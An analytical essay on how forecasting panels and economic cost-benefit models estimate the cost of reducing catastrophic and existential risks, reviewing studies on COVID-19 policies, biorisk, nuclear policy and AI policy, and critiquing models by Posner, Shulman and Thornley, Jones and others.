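*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a mask mandate during COVID-19. Governments are more likely to require masks when an outbreak is severe, so a forecaster who knows only that there will be a mandate should expect a worse outbreak. The forecaster may therefore predict more deaths with the mandate than without it, while still believing that masks save lives.

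In the invented example below, a mandate cuts deaths by a tenth in any outbreak.

| | Severe outbreak | Mild outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this outbreak | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the government requires masks | 80% | 20% |
| Deaths without a mandate | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Deaths with a mandate | 360,000 | 180,000 |

If there is a mandate, the chance of a severe outbreak is 80%, so the expected number of deaths is 324,000. If there is no mandate, the chance is 20% and the expected number is 240,000. Both forecasts are correct, but subtracting one from the other makes it look as if masks kill 84,000 people.

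Karger and colleagues address this problem by asking forecasters what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. Forecasters then learn nothing from the mandate about how bad the outbreak is. Expected deaths are 270,000 with an immediate mandate and 300,000 with a guarantee of no mandate, so the mandate saves an expected 30,000 lives.

They suggest subtracting the forecast for an immediate mandate from an ordinary forecast, which allows for the chance that the government will act anyway. In the example, the ordinary forecast is 282,000 deaths, which is 12,000 more than the forecast for an immediate mandate, so imposing the mandate now would save 12,000 lives. A funder of a campaign needs this smaller number because it leaves out the lives that a mandate would have saved without the campaign.

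The policy also has to start immediately. If the mandate were a year away, forecasters would have to consider every way the pandemic might have developed by then and estimate the mandate's effect in each case.

### Paying people to predict one another

Nobody can check a forecast about a policy that never happens, so forecasting tournaments can't reward people for being close to the real outcome, as they normally do. Reciprocal scoring instead divides forecasters into independent panels and pays each person for being close to the other panel's median.

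Karger and colleagues model a forecaster who cares both about being right and about the prize. If *a* is the weight she puts on the truth and *b* the weight she puts on the prize, her best answer is

*forecast = (a × her own estimate + b × the answer she expects from the others) ÷ (a + b)*

If a forecaster thinks the others are as well informed and unbiased as she is, she expects their estimate to match hers, so she reports what she believes. But if she thinks the risk is 1%, expects the others to say 5%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she should answer 4%. The method therefore depends on forecasters trusting one another's judgment, which is why Karger and colleagues recruit superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments.

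Their first study tested the method on questions whose answers could later be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online predicted ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and new COVID-19 cases in India. One group could win prizes for being close to the outcomes, another for being close to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, and a control group entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter.

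On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for conventional scoring, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the control group. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. When the measure also covered the ranges people gave around their best guesses, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than conventional scoring but still better than the control group. The superforecasters did best on best guesses, with a median of −0.87.

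This is good evidence that people work about as hard to predict a strong panel's forecasts as to predict real outcomes. It is weaker evidence about questions such as extinction, where neither panel has an outcome to match, because the superforecasters in this study could win prizes for matching the real outcomes.

### Ranking 13 COVID-19 policies

In the second study, run in August 2020, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters predicted American deaths from COVID-19, first as things stood and then under each of 11 policies and two bundles of policies, assuming each took effect immediately nationwide. Their prizes depended on how close they came to the other team's median rather than to the actual outcome.

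The table shows how many deaths the 22 forecasters in the final sample expected each policy to prevent in 2020. The middle column gives the median of their estimated reductions. The last column gives the median baseline forecast of 285,000 deaths minus the median forecast of deaths under the policy.

| Policy | Median reduction | Difference between medians |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term bundle: mask mandate, free masks, stay-at-home order | 48,000 | 48,812 |
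| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 | 35,000 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 | 22,250 | 23,900 |
| Federal mask mandate | 20,750 | 30,000 |
| Long-term bundle: closed schools, vaccine prize, contact tracing | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Making and distributing free masks | 16,500 | 25,000 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 | 18,200 |
| $100 billion for testing | 13,500 | 20,000 |
| Closing indoor dining | 10,250 | 18,746 |
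| Closing universities | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 | 18,300 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 7,500 | 12,000 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 | 15,000 |

The columns differ because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on another. Subtracting medians gives an estimate of 15,000 lives saved by the vaccine prize, although at least half of the forecasters expected it to save nobody that year. It also means the prize no longer ranks last.

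The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 between their orderings. They also thought the policies overlapped. The forecasters expected the short-term bundle to save 48,000 lives, while their separate estimates for its three parts add up to 64,750.

Some of the ranking fits later research. Karger and colleagues cite a study of 114 areas of Europe, which found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures and that strict mask rules were probably more effective than closing schools. But the forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, while several studies found only weak evidence that such orders work. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order the forecasters considered was stricter than most real ones. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Mantic Monday 11/15*, suggests another explanation: the researchers measured what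 the orders add to narrower restrictions, while the forecasters estimated the whole effect.

### Agreeing on a wrong answer

The two teams also both greatly underestimated deaths. Their median baseline forecast for 2020 was 285,000, but the United States recorded nearly 379,000. For 2021, their median forecast was about 110,000, with only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, a total the country passed before the end of September. Good forecasters can therefore agree and still be inaccurate, though this error doesn't make the ranking of policies wrong.

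Reciprocal scoring could encourage agreement on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. They would all say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious modelling. If the prize depends only on agreement, nobody gains by giving a different answer from the other two, whichever answer those two give.

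A panel will settle on the modelled answer if everyone knows that at least one person will do the work, and expects anyone else who does it to reach the same number. That assumption is reasonable for next month's oil price but much harder to defend for extinction, where careful people using the same evidence differ by a factor of a hundred or more. A panel could easily settle instead on a famous published figure, such as Ord's, because everyone expects the others to know it. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about the COVID-19 teams, who might all have found the same leading paper and copied its results.

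Forecasters also have a reason to ignore evidence they think the other panel lacks. Karger and colleagues propose large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%.

After the COVID-19 tournament, 12 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by about 15% on average. This gap is small compared with the disagreements about existential risk, but prizes and reputation may influence forecasters less when the question is far more speculative.

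Some questions ask forecasters to predict other people's answers, and readers can also mistake these predictions for predictions about the world. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents results from a panel on the future of AI, contained an error about one such question. The institute corrected the error after readers complained.

### Epidemics and AI safeguards

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, used paired forecasts for a danger closer to extinction. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause, accidentally or deliberately, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change that probability.

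| Scenario | Median expert's risk for the year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, says the safeguards would keep the leading models' weights private and make it harder to trick the models into giving dangerous help. The drop from 1.25% to 0.4% appears to be a reduction of 0.85 percentage points, enough to remove most of the risk that AI had added.

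Those are basis points of epidemic risk, though, and an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far from extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that 1 in 10,000 pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe. If the same ratio held for these epidemics, the reduction in existential risk would be 0.0085 basis points a year, and safeguards costing a hypothetical $100 million a year would cost about $12 billion per basis point. The ratio is probably too high for epidemics this small, so the true cost per basis point is probably higher.

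The reduction also applies only if AI enables half of non-experts to make the virus. If the chance of that were one in five, and the safeguards had no benefit otherwise, the cost would rise to $59 billion per basis point.

Subtracting the medians adds another uncertainty, because the difference between two medians can differ from the median reduction. Suppose that three experts put the risk without safeguards at 0.5%, 1.25% and 10%, and the risk with them at 0.4%, 1.2% and 0.3%, respectively. The medians are 1.25% and 0.4%, as in the study, which differ by 0.85 percentage points, but the median reduction is only 0.1 points. The mean reduction is 3.3 points, because the third expert's estimate falls by 9.7 points. Means avoid the subtraction problem, since the difference between two means always equals the mean difference, but a single extreme answer can dominate them.

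The study also provided an unplanned test of whether such conditional forecasts describe how people would change their minds. Most participants had expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the median expert's conditional forecast was a good guide, the baseline should have risen from 0.3% to about 1.5%.

A later panel still gave a median of 0.3%, although its definition also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. This is a reason to doubt that people accurately predict what they would think if an event happened, but it doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because the panels had different members.

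### Checking forecasts against a laboratory trial

The later panel had 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked them to predict the results of a randomised trial run by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use AI models from mid-2025.

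| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast of success | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Whole panel's median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual success on all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Researchers can rarely check a forecast of a causal effect, but here they could. The panel expected AI to roughly double the novices' success rate, but AI made no detectable difference. The percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. It does suggest that knowing virology helps little in predicting what novices will manage, although the panel was too small to settle whether superforecasters are generally better.

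The result had a limited effect on estimates of the risk of a large outbreak. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, the median would rise to 0.7%. So the panel treated a fivefold increase in laboratory success as roughly doubling the risk. No trial can check this second step, from laboratory success to outbreak risk, and an estimate of extinction risk would need further steps after it.

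### Nuclear policies and a cost

An analyst who wants a cost per basis point also needs to know how much spending changes the chance that a policy is adopted. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters to estimate the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, how much each of six general policies would lower that probability, and how much more likely each policy would become if a non-profit had $500 million to promote it.

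They told participants to count only a policy's causal effect, such as fewer weapons after an arms treaty, and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between countries.

The two favourite policies were a secure communications network for the leaders of nuclear-armed states, and "failsafe reviews", in which each state looks for ways its weapons might go off by accident or misunderstanding. Multiplying the median answers gives

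*reduction = baseline risk × relative reduction × rise in the chance of adoption*

| Policy and panel | Baseline | Relative reduction | Rise in chance of adoption | Basis points of catastrophe risk | Cost per basis point of catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, experts | 5% | 25% | 10 points | 12.5 | $40 million |
| Reviews, experts | 5% | 20% | 15 points | 15 | $33 million |
| Network, superforecasters | 1% | 15% | 8 points | 1.2 | $420 million |
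| Reviews, superforecasters | 1% | 10% | 3 points | 0.3 | $1.7 billion |

If 2% of these catastrophes were existential, as Ord's figures imply for full-scale nuclear war, the costs would be 50 times higher. They would range from $1.7 billion per basis point, using the experts' figures for failsafe reviews, to $83 billion, using the superforecasters' figures for the same policy. A war that kills 10 million people could be much smaller than the wars Ord had in mind, so even these estimates may be too low.

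Williams, Karger and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness. They asked about only one threshold, and most of the benefit of nuclear policies may come from preventing much larger and rarer wars. A policy that stops a regional conflict might do little to prevent a global one. Multiplying the median answers to several questions also doesn't give the median of the products each forecaster would get from their own answers, for the same reason that the two columns in the COVID-19 table differ.

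Even so, the calculation shows where the panels disagree. For failsafe reviews, they differ by a factor of five on the baseline, two on the policy's effect and five on what the money would achieve. A funder could seek evidence on the last of these by studying past campaigns for similar policies.

### AI policies

Forecasters have said much less about how a particular AI policy would change the chance of extinction. In the closest studies, they answered questions about an event that would come before extinction or about the speed of AI progress.

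In 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus held a workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies. The median forecast gave a 90% chance that AI agents would recursively improve themselves if governments didn't restrict models' access to their own programming interfaces, and a 67% chance if they did. Adding export controls on powerful models lowered the forecast to 60%. On average, only five or six people answered each question.

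If the forecasts are taken at face value, the access restrictions would lower the chance of self-improvement by 23 percentage points. If self-improvement raised extinction risk by one percentage point (an invented figure), the restrictions would reduce extinction risk by 23 basis points. But the participants gave the restrictions only a 7% chance of happening by 2027. A campaign that raised this chance to 8% would reduce extinction risk by 0.23 basis points on average.

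The workshop also provided an AI example similar to the mask mandate. Participants put the chance that the United States would limit the computing power used for training at 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and at 10% otherwise. If the chance of such a catastrophe is 50%, then the chance that one has happened is 75% in worlds with limits and 44% in worlds without them. Someone could misread this difference as evidence that limits cause catastrophes, when it arises because catastrophes make limits more likely.

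In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger panel about AI progress. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. If the speed of progress caused the whole difference, a policy that made rapid progress one percentage point less likely and slow progress one point more likely would cut the risk by 8 basis points.

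Speed may not cause the whole difference. Rapid progress is more likely in a world where companies are racing and governments don't intervene, and that world might be more dangerous at any speed. The panel did say that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, but this kind of forecast can't separate the effect of speed from the effects of those other conditions. To estimate the effect of a slowdown, researchers would have to describe a specific policy and ask forecasters to assume that a government imposes it tomorrow.

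### Very small probabilities

Most evidence that some people forecast well comes from questions that resolve within one to six months and concern fairly common events. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored longer-range forecasts from 1988 and 1997. They chose changes in national borders and in which countries have nuclear weapons, because these happen slowly and have known causes. Forecasters have no past cases of human extinction from which to learn its causes.

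A track record builds up slowly when the probabilities are small. Suppose one person puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.25%. A year without an epidemic is 99.7% likely according to the first and 98.75% likely according to the second, so it favours the first by a ratio of only 1.01. After 50 years without an epidemic, the ratio would still be about 1.6.

Without feedback, forecasters' opinions stay far apart. Among Parry and colleagues' forecasters, the middle half of the first estimates of outbreak risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a gap almost as wide. Participants worried about AI gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (which includes extinction) by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12%. A policy that removed a tenth of the risk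 would lower it by 200 basis points by the first group's estimate and 1.2 by the second's.

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, on Narayanan and Kapoor's blog *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that governments shouldn't rely on such forecasts at all. That seems right for a cost per basis point, since any error in the baseline carries over into it. The argument is less convincing for choosing between two policies against the same danger, because the baseline cancels out. The superforecasters and nuclear experts disagreed fivefold about the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, but both groups expected that, if adopted, the communications network would reduce that risk somewhat more than failsafe reviews would.

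Forecasters also have difficulty estimating small effects. A forecaster who rounds to the nearest tenth of a percentage point will give the same answer before and after a policy that removes 0.01 percentage points of risk. Asking what percentage of the risk the policy removes avoids this rounding, but few people can tell a 0.1% relative reduction from a 0.01% one. Paired forecasts are therefore better suited to national laws and treaties than to a single grant. For grants, funders sometimes ask people to compare the value of two projects.

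### AI forecasters

AI forecasters now perform close to the level of human professionals on short-range questions, and they can answer far more of them. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), a collection of political forecasts, includes AI answers to many questions but expert answers to only six.

Human panels are already affordable for large policies. Williams, Karger and colleagues paid their participants $525 each on average, or about $79,000 in total, which is less than 0.02% of the cost of a $500 million campaign. The experts' time was scarcer than the money, since half of all participants spent nine hours or more on the surveys. AI makes the biggest difference for smaller decisions, where a panel could cost as much as the project.

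It also makes consistency checks cheap. In the Metaculus workshop, the 7% chance of restrictions and the two conditional forecasts imply

*0.07 × 67% + 0.93 × 90% = 88.4%*

for the overall chance of self-improvement. An analyst could ask an AI forecaster for this number separately, reword all the questions, and discard policy estimates that change with the wording. Passing such a test shows only that the answers fit together.

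Researchers are already trying AI in place of expert panels. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses human experts alongside AI-simulated ones to estimate how much AI would help an attacker. Both groups follow a version of the Delphi method, in which panel members give estimates, discuss their reasons, then revise the estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that simulated experts have produced coherent and plausible estimates for cybersecurity, but that the problem of checking them against real outcomes is still unsolved.

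Forecasting is even harder in biology. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of recorded incidents, while biosecurity experts have almost no sophisticated modern attacks to learn from. An AI forecaster lacks the same evidence. Good forecasts of next month's elections don't show that it can judge how a screening law would change the risk of extinction.

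Reciprocal scoring would help little if the panels were copies of one model. The copies would probably agree because they had learned from the same text, and a thousand of them might provide little more information than one. Panels of different models would be better, but their training data still overlap.

The problem with the mask mandate also remains. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that AI evaluators with access to companies' code and research notes should forecast the chance of a biological disaster if a company deploys a model. Regulators would act when the forecast was too high. But a company is more likely to deploy a model that has passed its own safety tests, so deployment is a sign that the model is safer. To keep this from lowering the forecast, regulators would have to ask how likely a disaster would be if the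 company deployed the model immediately, whatever its remaining tests might show.

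## Government cost-benefit models and the reduction they assume

Forecasters try to estimate how much a policy would change a risk. Economists who study catastrophes usually start with the harm a catastrophe would do, and ask whether preventing it is worth the money. Spending passes their test if

*fall in probability × loss from the catastrophe > cost*

They can estimate the loss from population figures and from what people pay to avoid danger. The fall in probability is the effect of the spending, and economic data don't supply it. For a fall of one basis point, the test becomes

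*break-even cost per basis point = loss ÷ 10,000*

A catastrophe that would do $1 quadrillion of damage justifies paying up to $100 billion to reduce its probability by one basis point. That amount is the most worth paying, not a measurement of what the reduction would cost.

### Posner's inverse method

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, wanted to avoid guessing the probability of disasters that have never happened. In his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), he took what the government was already spending and worked out the probability at which it would break even:

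*implied yearly probability = yearly spending ÷ loss*

In a talk reported by Reason, he imagined a bioterrorist plague that kills 100 million Americans. He valued each life at $7 million and added $300 trillion for pain and suffering, for a total of $1 quadrillion. The federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack, so the implied probability is 1 in 500,000 a year. Someone who thinks the attack is more likely than that might conclude that the government should spend more.

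That conclusion also assumes that the $2 billion would remove the whole risk, because the division gives the fall in probability that the spending has to achieve to break even. If the research would stop only one attack in a hundred, it breaks even at a yearly chance of attack of 1 in 5,000. If further research would stop no attacks, no probability of attack could justify paying for it.

A cost-benefit model can be useful for finding how much an intervention must reduce a risk to break even. Insurance Journal (2017) describes Posner's figures for an asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people. At $2 million a life, the loss is $3 quadrillion, and at odds of 1 in 250,000 a year, the expected loss is $12 billion a year. The programme that AI Impacts costed at $250 million a year would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of such an impact by 1 in 12 million, about 2% of the risk. Engineers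 could reasonably discuss whether a survey and a deflection system would achieve that reduction.

Posner (2006) adds in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* that yearly costs have to be compared with yearly losses. A tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century kills 2,500 a year on average, so a warning system's annual budget has to be compared with 2,500 deaths.

The size of the loss is also less certain than it looks. In his book, Posner puts the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. That is less than his estimate for the deaths of 100 million Americans, because it values each person then alive at only about $100,000. At that value, reducing extinction risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) is worth $60 billion. At $7 million per person, it would be worth about $4 trillion.

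In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, Parson (2007) was persuaded by its case for taking these risks seriously but found its analytic framework thin and unevenly applied. One of Posner's examples was a particle accelerator that might create strangelets, hypothetical particles that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same matter. Physicists' upper limits on the probability ranged from 1 in 50,000 a year to 1 in 500 billion, depending on their assumptions. If the loss is valued at $600 trillion, removing the risk is worth at most $12 billion a year under the highest limit and at most $1,200 a year under the lowest.

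### The value of a statistical life

Governments put a price on safety based on how much people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This amount is called the value of a statistical life. Researchers estimate it by asking people directly, or by observing what people pay for bicycle helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs.

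Shulman and Thornley use the US Department of Transportation's figures for 2021, which range from $7 million to $16.5 million, with a central value of $11.8 million. These figures come from small risks to individuals. Nobody has observed what people would pay to avoid a small chance that most of humanity dies together. Shulman and Thornley suspect they would pay more, since death in a nuclear winter is worse than death in a traffic accident.

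### Shulman and Thornley's package

Shulman and Thornley start from a list of measures they want the American government to fund. These include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety and governance. The list also includes the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that would look for new pathogens in rivers and wastewater. Shulman and Thornley expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years.

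| Item | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Biodefence measures in the 2023 federal budget request, extended to ten years | $176.4 billion |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory | $122.4 billion |
| Larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Nuclear measures | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

Shulman and Thornley claim that the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, and call 0.5 points a better estimate. To make the lower figure plausible, they ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This restates the 0.1-point reduction, so although it may help readers consult their intuitions, it provides no evidence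 that the measures work. They acknowledge that a full defence would need more space than they have.

The rest of the calculation is standard. A global catastrophe, as they define it, kills at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so a fall of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. They use the lowest value of a life and discount by 7% a year for ten years:

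*181,500 × $7 million ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion*

The benefit exceeds the $400 billion cost, and about 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive. With a 0.5-point reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

The package costs $40 billion per basis point of catastrophe risk if it lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and $8 billion if it lowers it by 0.5. On Ord's figures for the century, about 13 of the 18 percentage points of catastrophe risk are existential. Most of the rest is the risk of nuclear wars, because he expects humanity to recover from nearly all of them. If the package reduces all three dangers in proportion, it costs $11 billion to $55 billion per basis point of existential risk. If its whole effect came from preventing nuclear wars, it would cost $400 billion to $2 trillion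 per basis point of existential risk, 50 times the catastrophe figure.

The list of costs makes the 0.5-point reduction harder to accept. About $300 billion of the $320 billion goes to biological threats, but Ord's estimate of a 3% risk from engineered pandemics this century works out to only about 0.3 points per decade. Even if the biological measures eliminated all of that risk, the $20 billion for nuclear weapons and AI would have to cut risk by another 0.2 points, or about an eighth of the risk from those two. Shulman and Thornley think the pandemic risk is higher than 0.3 points, because Ord's figure leaves out pandemics from which humanity would recover.

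A reduction much smaller than 0.5 percentage points could justify funding the package, however. Posner's method, applied to their numbers, implies that spending $400 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 points under the cautious assumptions, or 0.025 under the generous ones. That is 1% to 3% of the 1.85% risk they estimate for the decade. Someone who expects only a tenth of the reduction they estimate could still support the spending, but only by accepting the generous assumptions about everything else.

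### Jones's curve

Jones includes an explicit function linking spending on AI safety to the risk of extinction:

*δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)*

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, which he sets at 1% over the next ten years, and φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, which he sets at half. Spending, x, is a share of GDP over the whole period. As x rises, the avoidable half of the risk shrinks towards zero and the other half remains.

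The effectiveness of the spending depends on α, which nobody has measured. Jones replaces it with a question that is easier to think about: what fraction of the avoidable risk would spending a whole year's GDP remove? If that fraction is ξ and the period lasts T years, then

*α = −T × ln(1 − ξ)*

With his baseline ξ of 50%, α is about 6.9. He cites no study of safety spending to support the 50%. His comparison with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%, is about how much people will pay for safety, not how much the spending reduces risk.

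The table shows how his recommendation changes with ξ when the other inputs stay at their baseline values. The first row follows from his condition for spending nothing.

| Avoidable risk removed by one year's GDP (ξ) | Recommended spending, per year | Avoidable risk removed at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | nothing | 0% |
| 20% | 7.2% of GDP | 15% |
| 50% | 15.8% of GDP | 67% |
| 80% | 12.5% of GDP | 87% |

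The model's recommended spending is zero when ξ is below about 15%. When ξ is 20%, recommended spending is about twice the share of GDP that the United States spends on defence. Recommended spending is lower when ξ is 80% because less money is enough to remove most of the avoidable risk.

The March 2025 draft appears to contain an error, which shows up when its baseline case is converted to the common unit. American GDP is about $28 trillion, so spending 1% of it a year for ten years costs $2.8 trillion. On Jones's curve, this removes about 3.3 basis points of risk, at $840 billion per basis point. At his value of life, removing a basis point is worth only about $340 billion, so even the first 1% shouldn't pass the cost-benefit test, let alone 15.8%.

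The equation seems to use ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption to calculate the cost. With all ten years of cost included, the first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety at the baseline values, and the best level of spending is zero.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in a third of the runs. With the full cost included, it would be zero in most runs.

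In the corrected model, some spending is still worthwhile if the ten-year risk exceeds about 2.4% and the other baseline values are unchanged. At a risk of 5%, one of the median estimates in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, optimal spending in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP a year. All the results still depend on the assumed 50%.

### Growiec and Prettner: paying to remove the whole risk

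In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) imagine a benevolent planner who decides for all of humanity. They ask how much extinction risk the planner would accept in return for the rapid growth that advanced AI might bring, and what share of consumption the planner would give up to remove the risk entirely. They do not model how spending affects the risk.

The first answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists measure with the parameter θ. Suppose AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and the planner discounts the future at 3%.

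- If θ is 1, the planner accepts up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction.
- If θ is 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the limit is 0.28% (one sentence of the paper misprints it as 0.0028%).
- If θ is 2, the limit is about 0.001%.

For the second question they use a θ of 1, which makes the planner more tolerant of extinction risk than the value they consider realistic would. With the same growth and discount rates, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At 30% growth, consumption rises eightfold in about seven years, so the planner is in effect accepting a seven-year delay in reaching each level of consumption.

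Growiec and Prettner compare such figures with actual spending on AI safety, about $50 million in 2020, and conclude that underinvestment is "colossal". The comparison shows that an effective programme would be worth vastly more than $50 million, but not that a larger budget would buy one. The model doesn't relate spending to risk, so it doesn't give a cost per basis point of risk reduction.

### Halving everything for a century

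*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, published in the journal *Risks* in December 2025, assumes a 50% reduction in all non-natural catastrophic risk from 2026 to 2125. The 50% comes from Matheny's asteroid calculation, where it was also an assumption. The paper mentions cutting emissions and restricting information about modified viruses as ways to lower the risk, but doesn't estimate how much either would contribute to the 50%.

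The model assumes that humanity faces the same probability of extinction, *R*, every year. Halving *R* for a century adds 35 to 49 years to humanity's expected survival across the range of risks that the paper takes from published expert opinions. The result is stable because the size of the risk largely cancels out. For small risks, the halving raises the chance of surviving the century by about 50 × *R*, and humanity can then expect to last about another 1/*R* years, so the gain is

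*50 × R × 1/R = 50 years*

When the risk is higher, the halving removes more of it, but the future it protects is expected to be shorter. These effects roughly offset each other, so the model gives similar benefits whether the risk over the century is 7% or 77%, even though the halving lowers that risk by about 350 basis points in the first case and 2,500 in the second.

The paper multiplies the extra years by the world's population and average income, and gives two conflicting totals, $1,315–1,831 trillion and $3,582–4,988 trillion. The higher range is probably intended, because it implies world output of about $102 trillion a year, close to the actual figure, while the lower range implies only $37 trillion. On the higher range, a basis point is worth between $1.4 trillion and $14 trillion to the world. The model includes no cost, so a government couldn't use it to choose between two programmes.

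### Lewis: counting only people alive today

Many people think it matters less to bring future people into existence than to help those who already exist. Lewis's essay, *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimates what preventing extinction is worth on that view. He starts with 7.6 billion people who have an average of 32.5 years left to live, or 247 billion life-years in total. He puts extinction risk at 1% over the century, which is 1 in 10,000 a year, and supposes that $1 billion a year would cut it by a hundredth:

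*0.0001 × 0.01 × 247 billion = 247,000 life-years a year*

That comes to about $4,000 per life-year. Lewis's simulation gives a mean of $9,200 and a range of $1,500 to $26,000. The mean is higher, probably because a few very expensive draws raise it. He concludes that reducing extinction risk is more cost-effective than extra health care in rich countries but probably less so than the best global health charities.

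Paying $1 billion for a hundredth of a basis point is equivalent to paying $100 billion per basis point. This is close to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $125 billion, but Lewis borrowed the 1% from them, so the agreement is not independent support for either estimate. They chose the 1% for health systems facing engineered pandemics, whereas Lewis applies it to extinction from any cause and to an unspecified "project X".

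Readers of the essay offered very different reductions. One supposed that an extra $1 billion of AI safety research would cut a 10% risk by a hundredth, or 0.1 percentage points, which is $100 million per basis point. Another described a model in which 10,000 researchers working for ten years lower the risk by one percentage point for £5 billion, or £50 million per basis point, but added that the true cost should be at least 10 or 100 times higher.

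The same reader recalled that the Oxford Prioritisation Project had used an approach like Posner's. The project asked how much £10,000 would have to reduce existential risk to do as much good as giving the money to the Against Malaria Foundation. The answer was 4 parts in 10 billion, which sets a limit of about £2.5 billion per basis point of risk reduction. Lewis's assumed project costs far more than that.

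### Evidence of an effect, or only its value

| Model | Where the reduction comes from | Cost per basis point | Worth of a basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posner, bioterrorism | Spending treated as removing the whole risk | not estimated | $100 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley | Their own judgement of listed measures | $8–40 billion | $65–161 billion |
| Jones, first 1% of GDP | Assumed curve | $840 billion | $340 billion |
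| Growiec and Prettner | Complete removal assumed | not estimated | not given in dollars |
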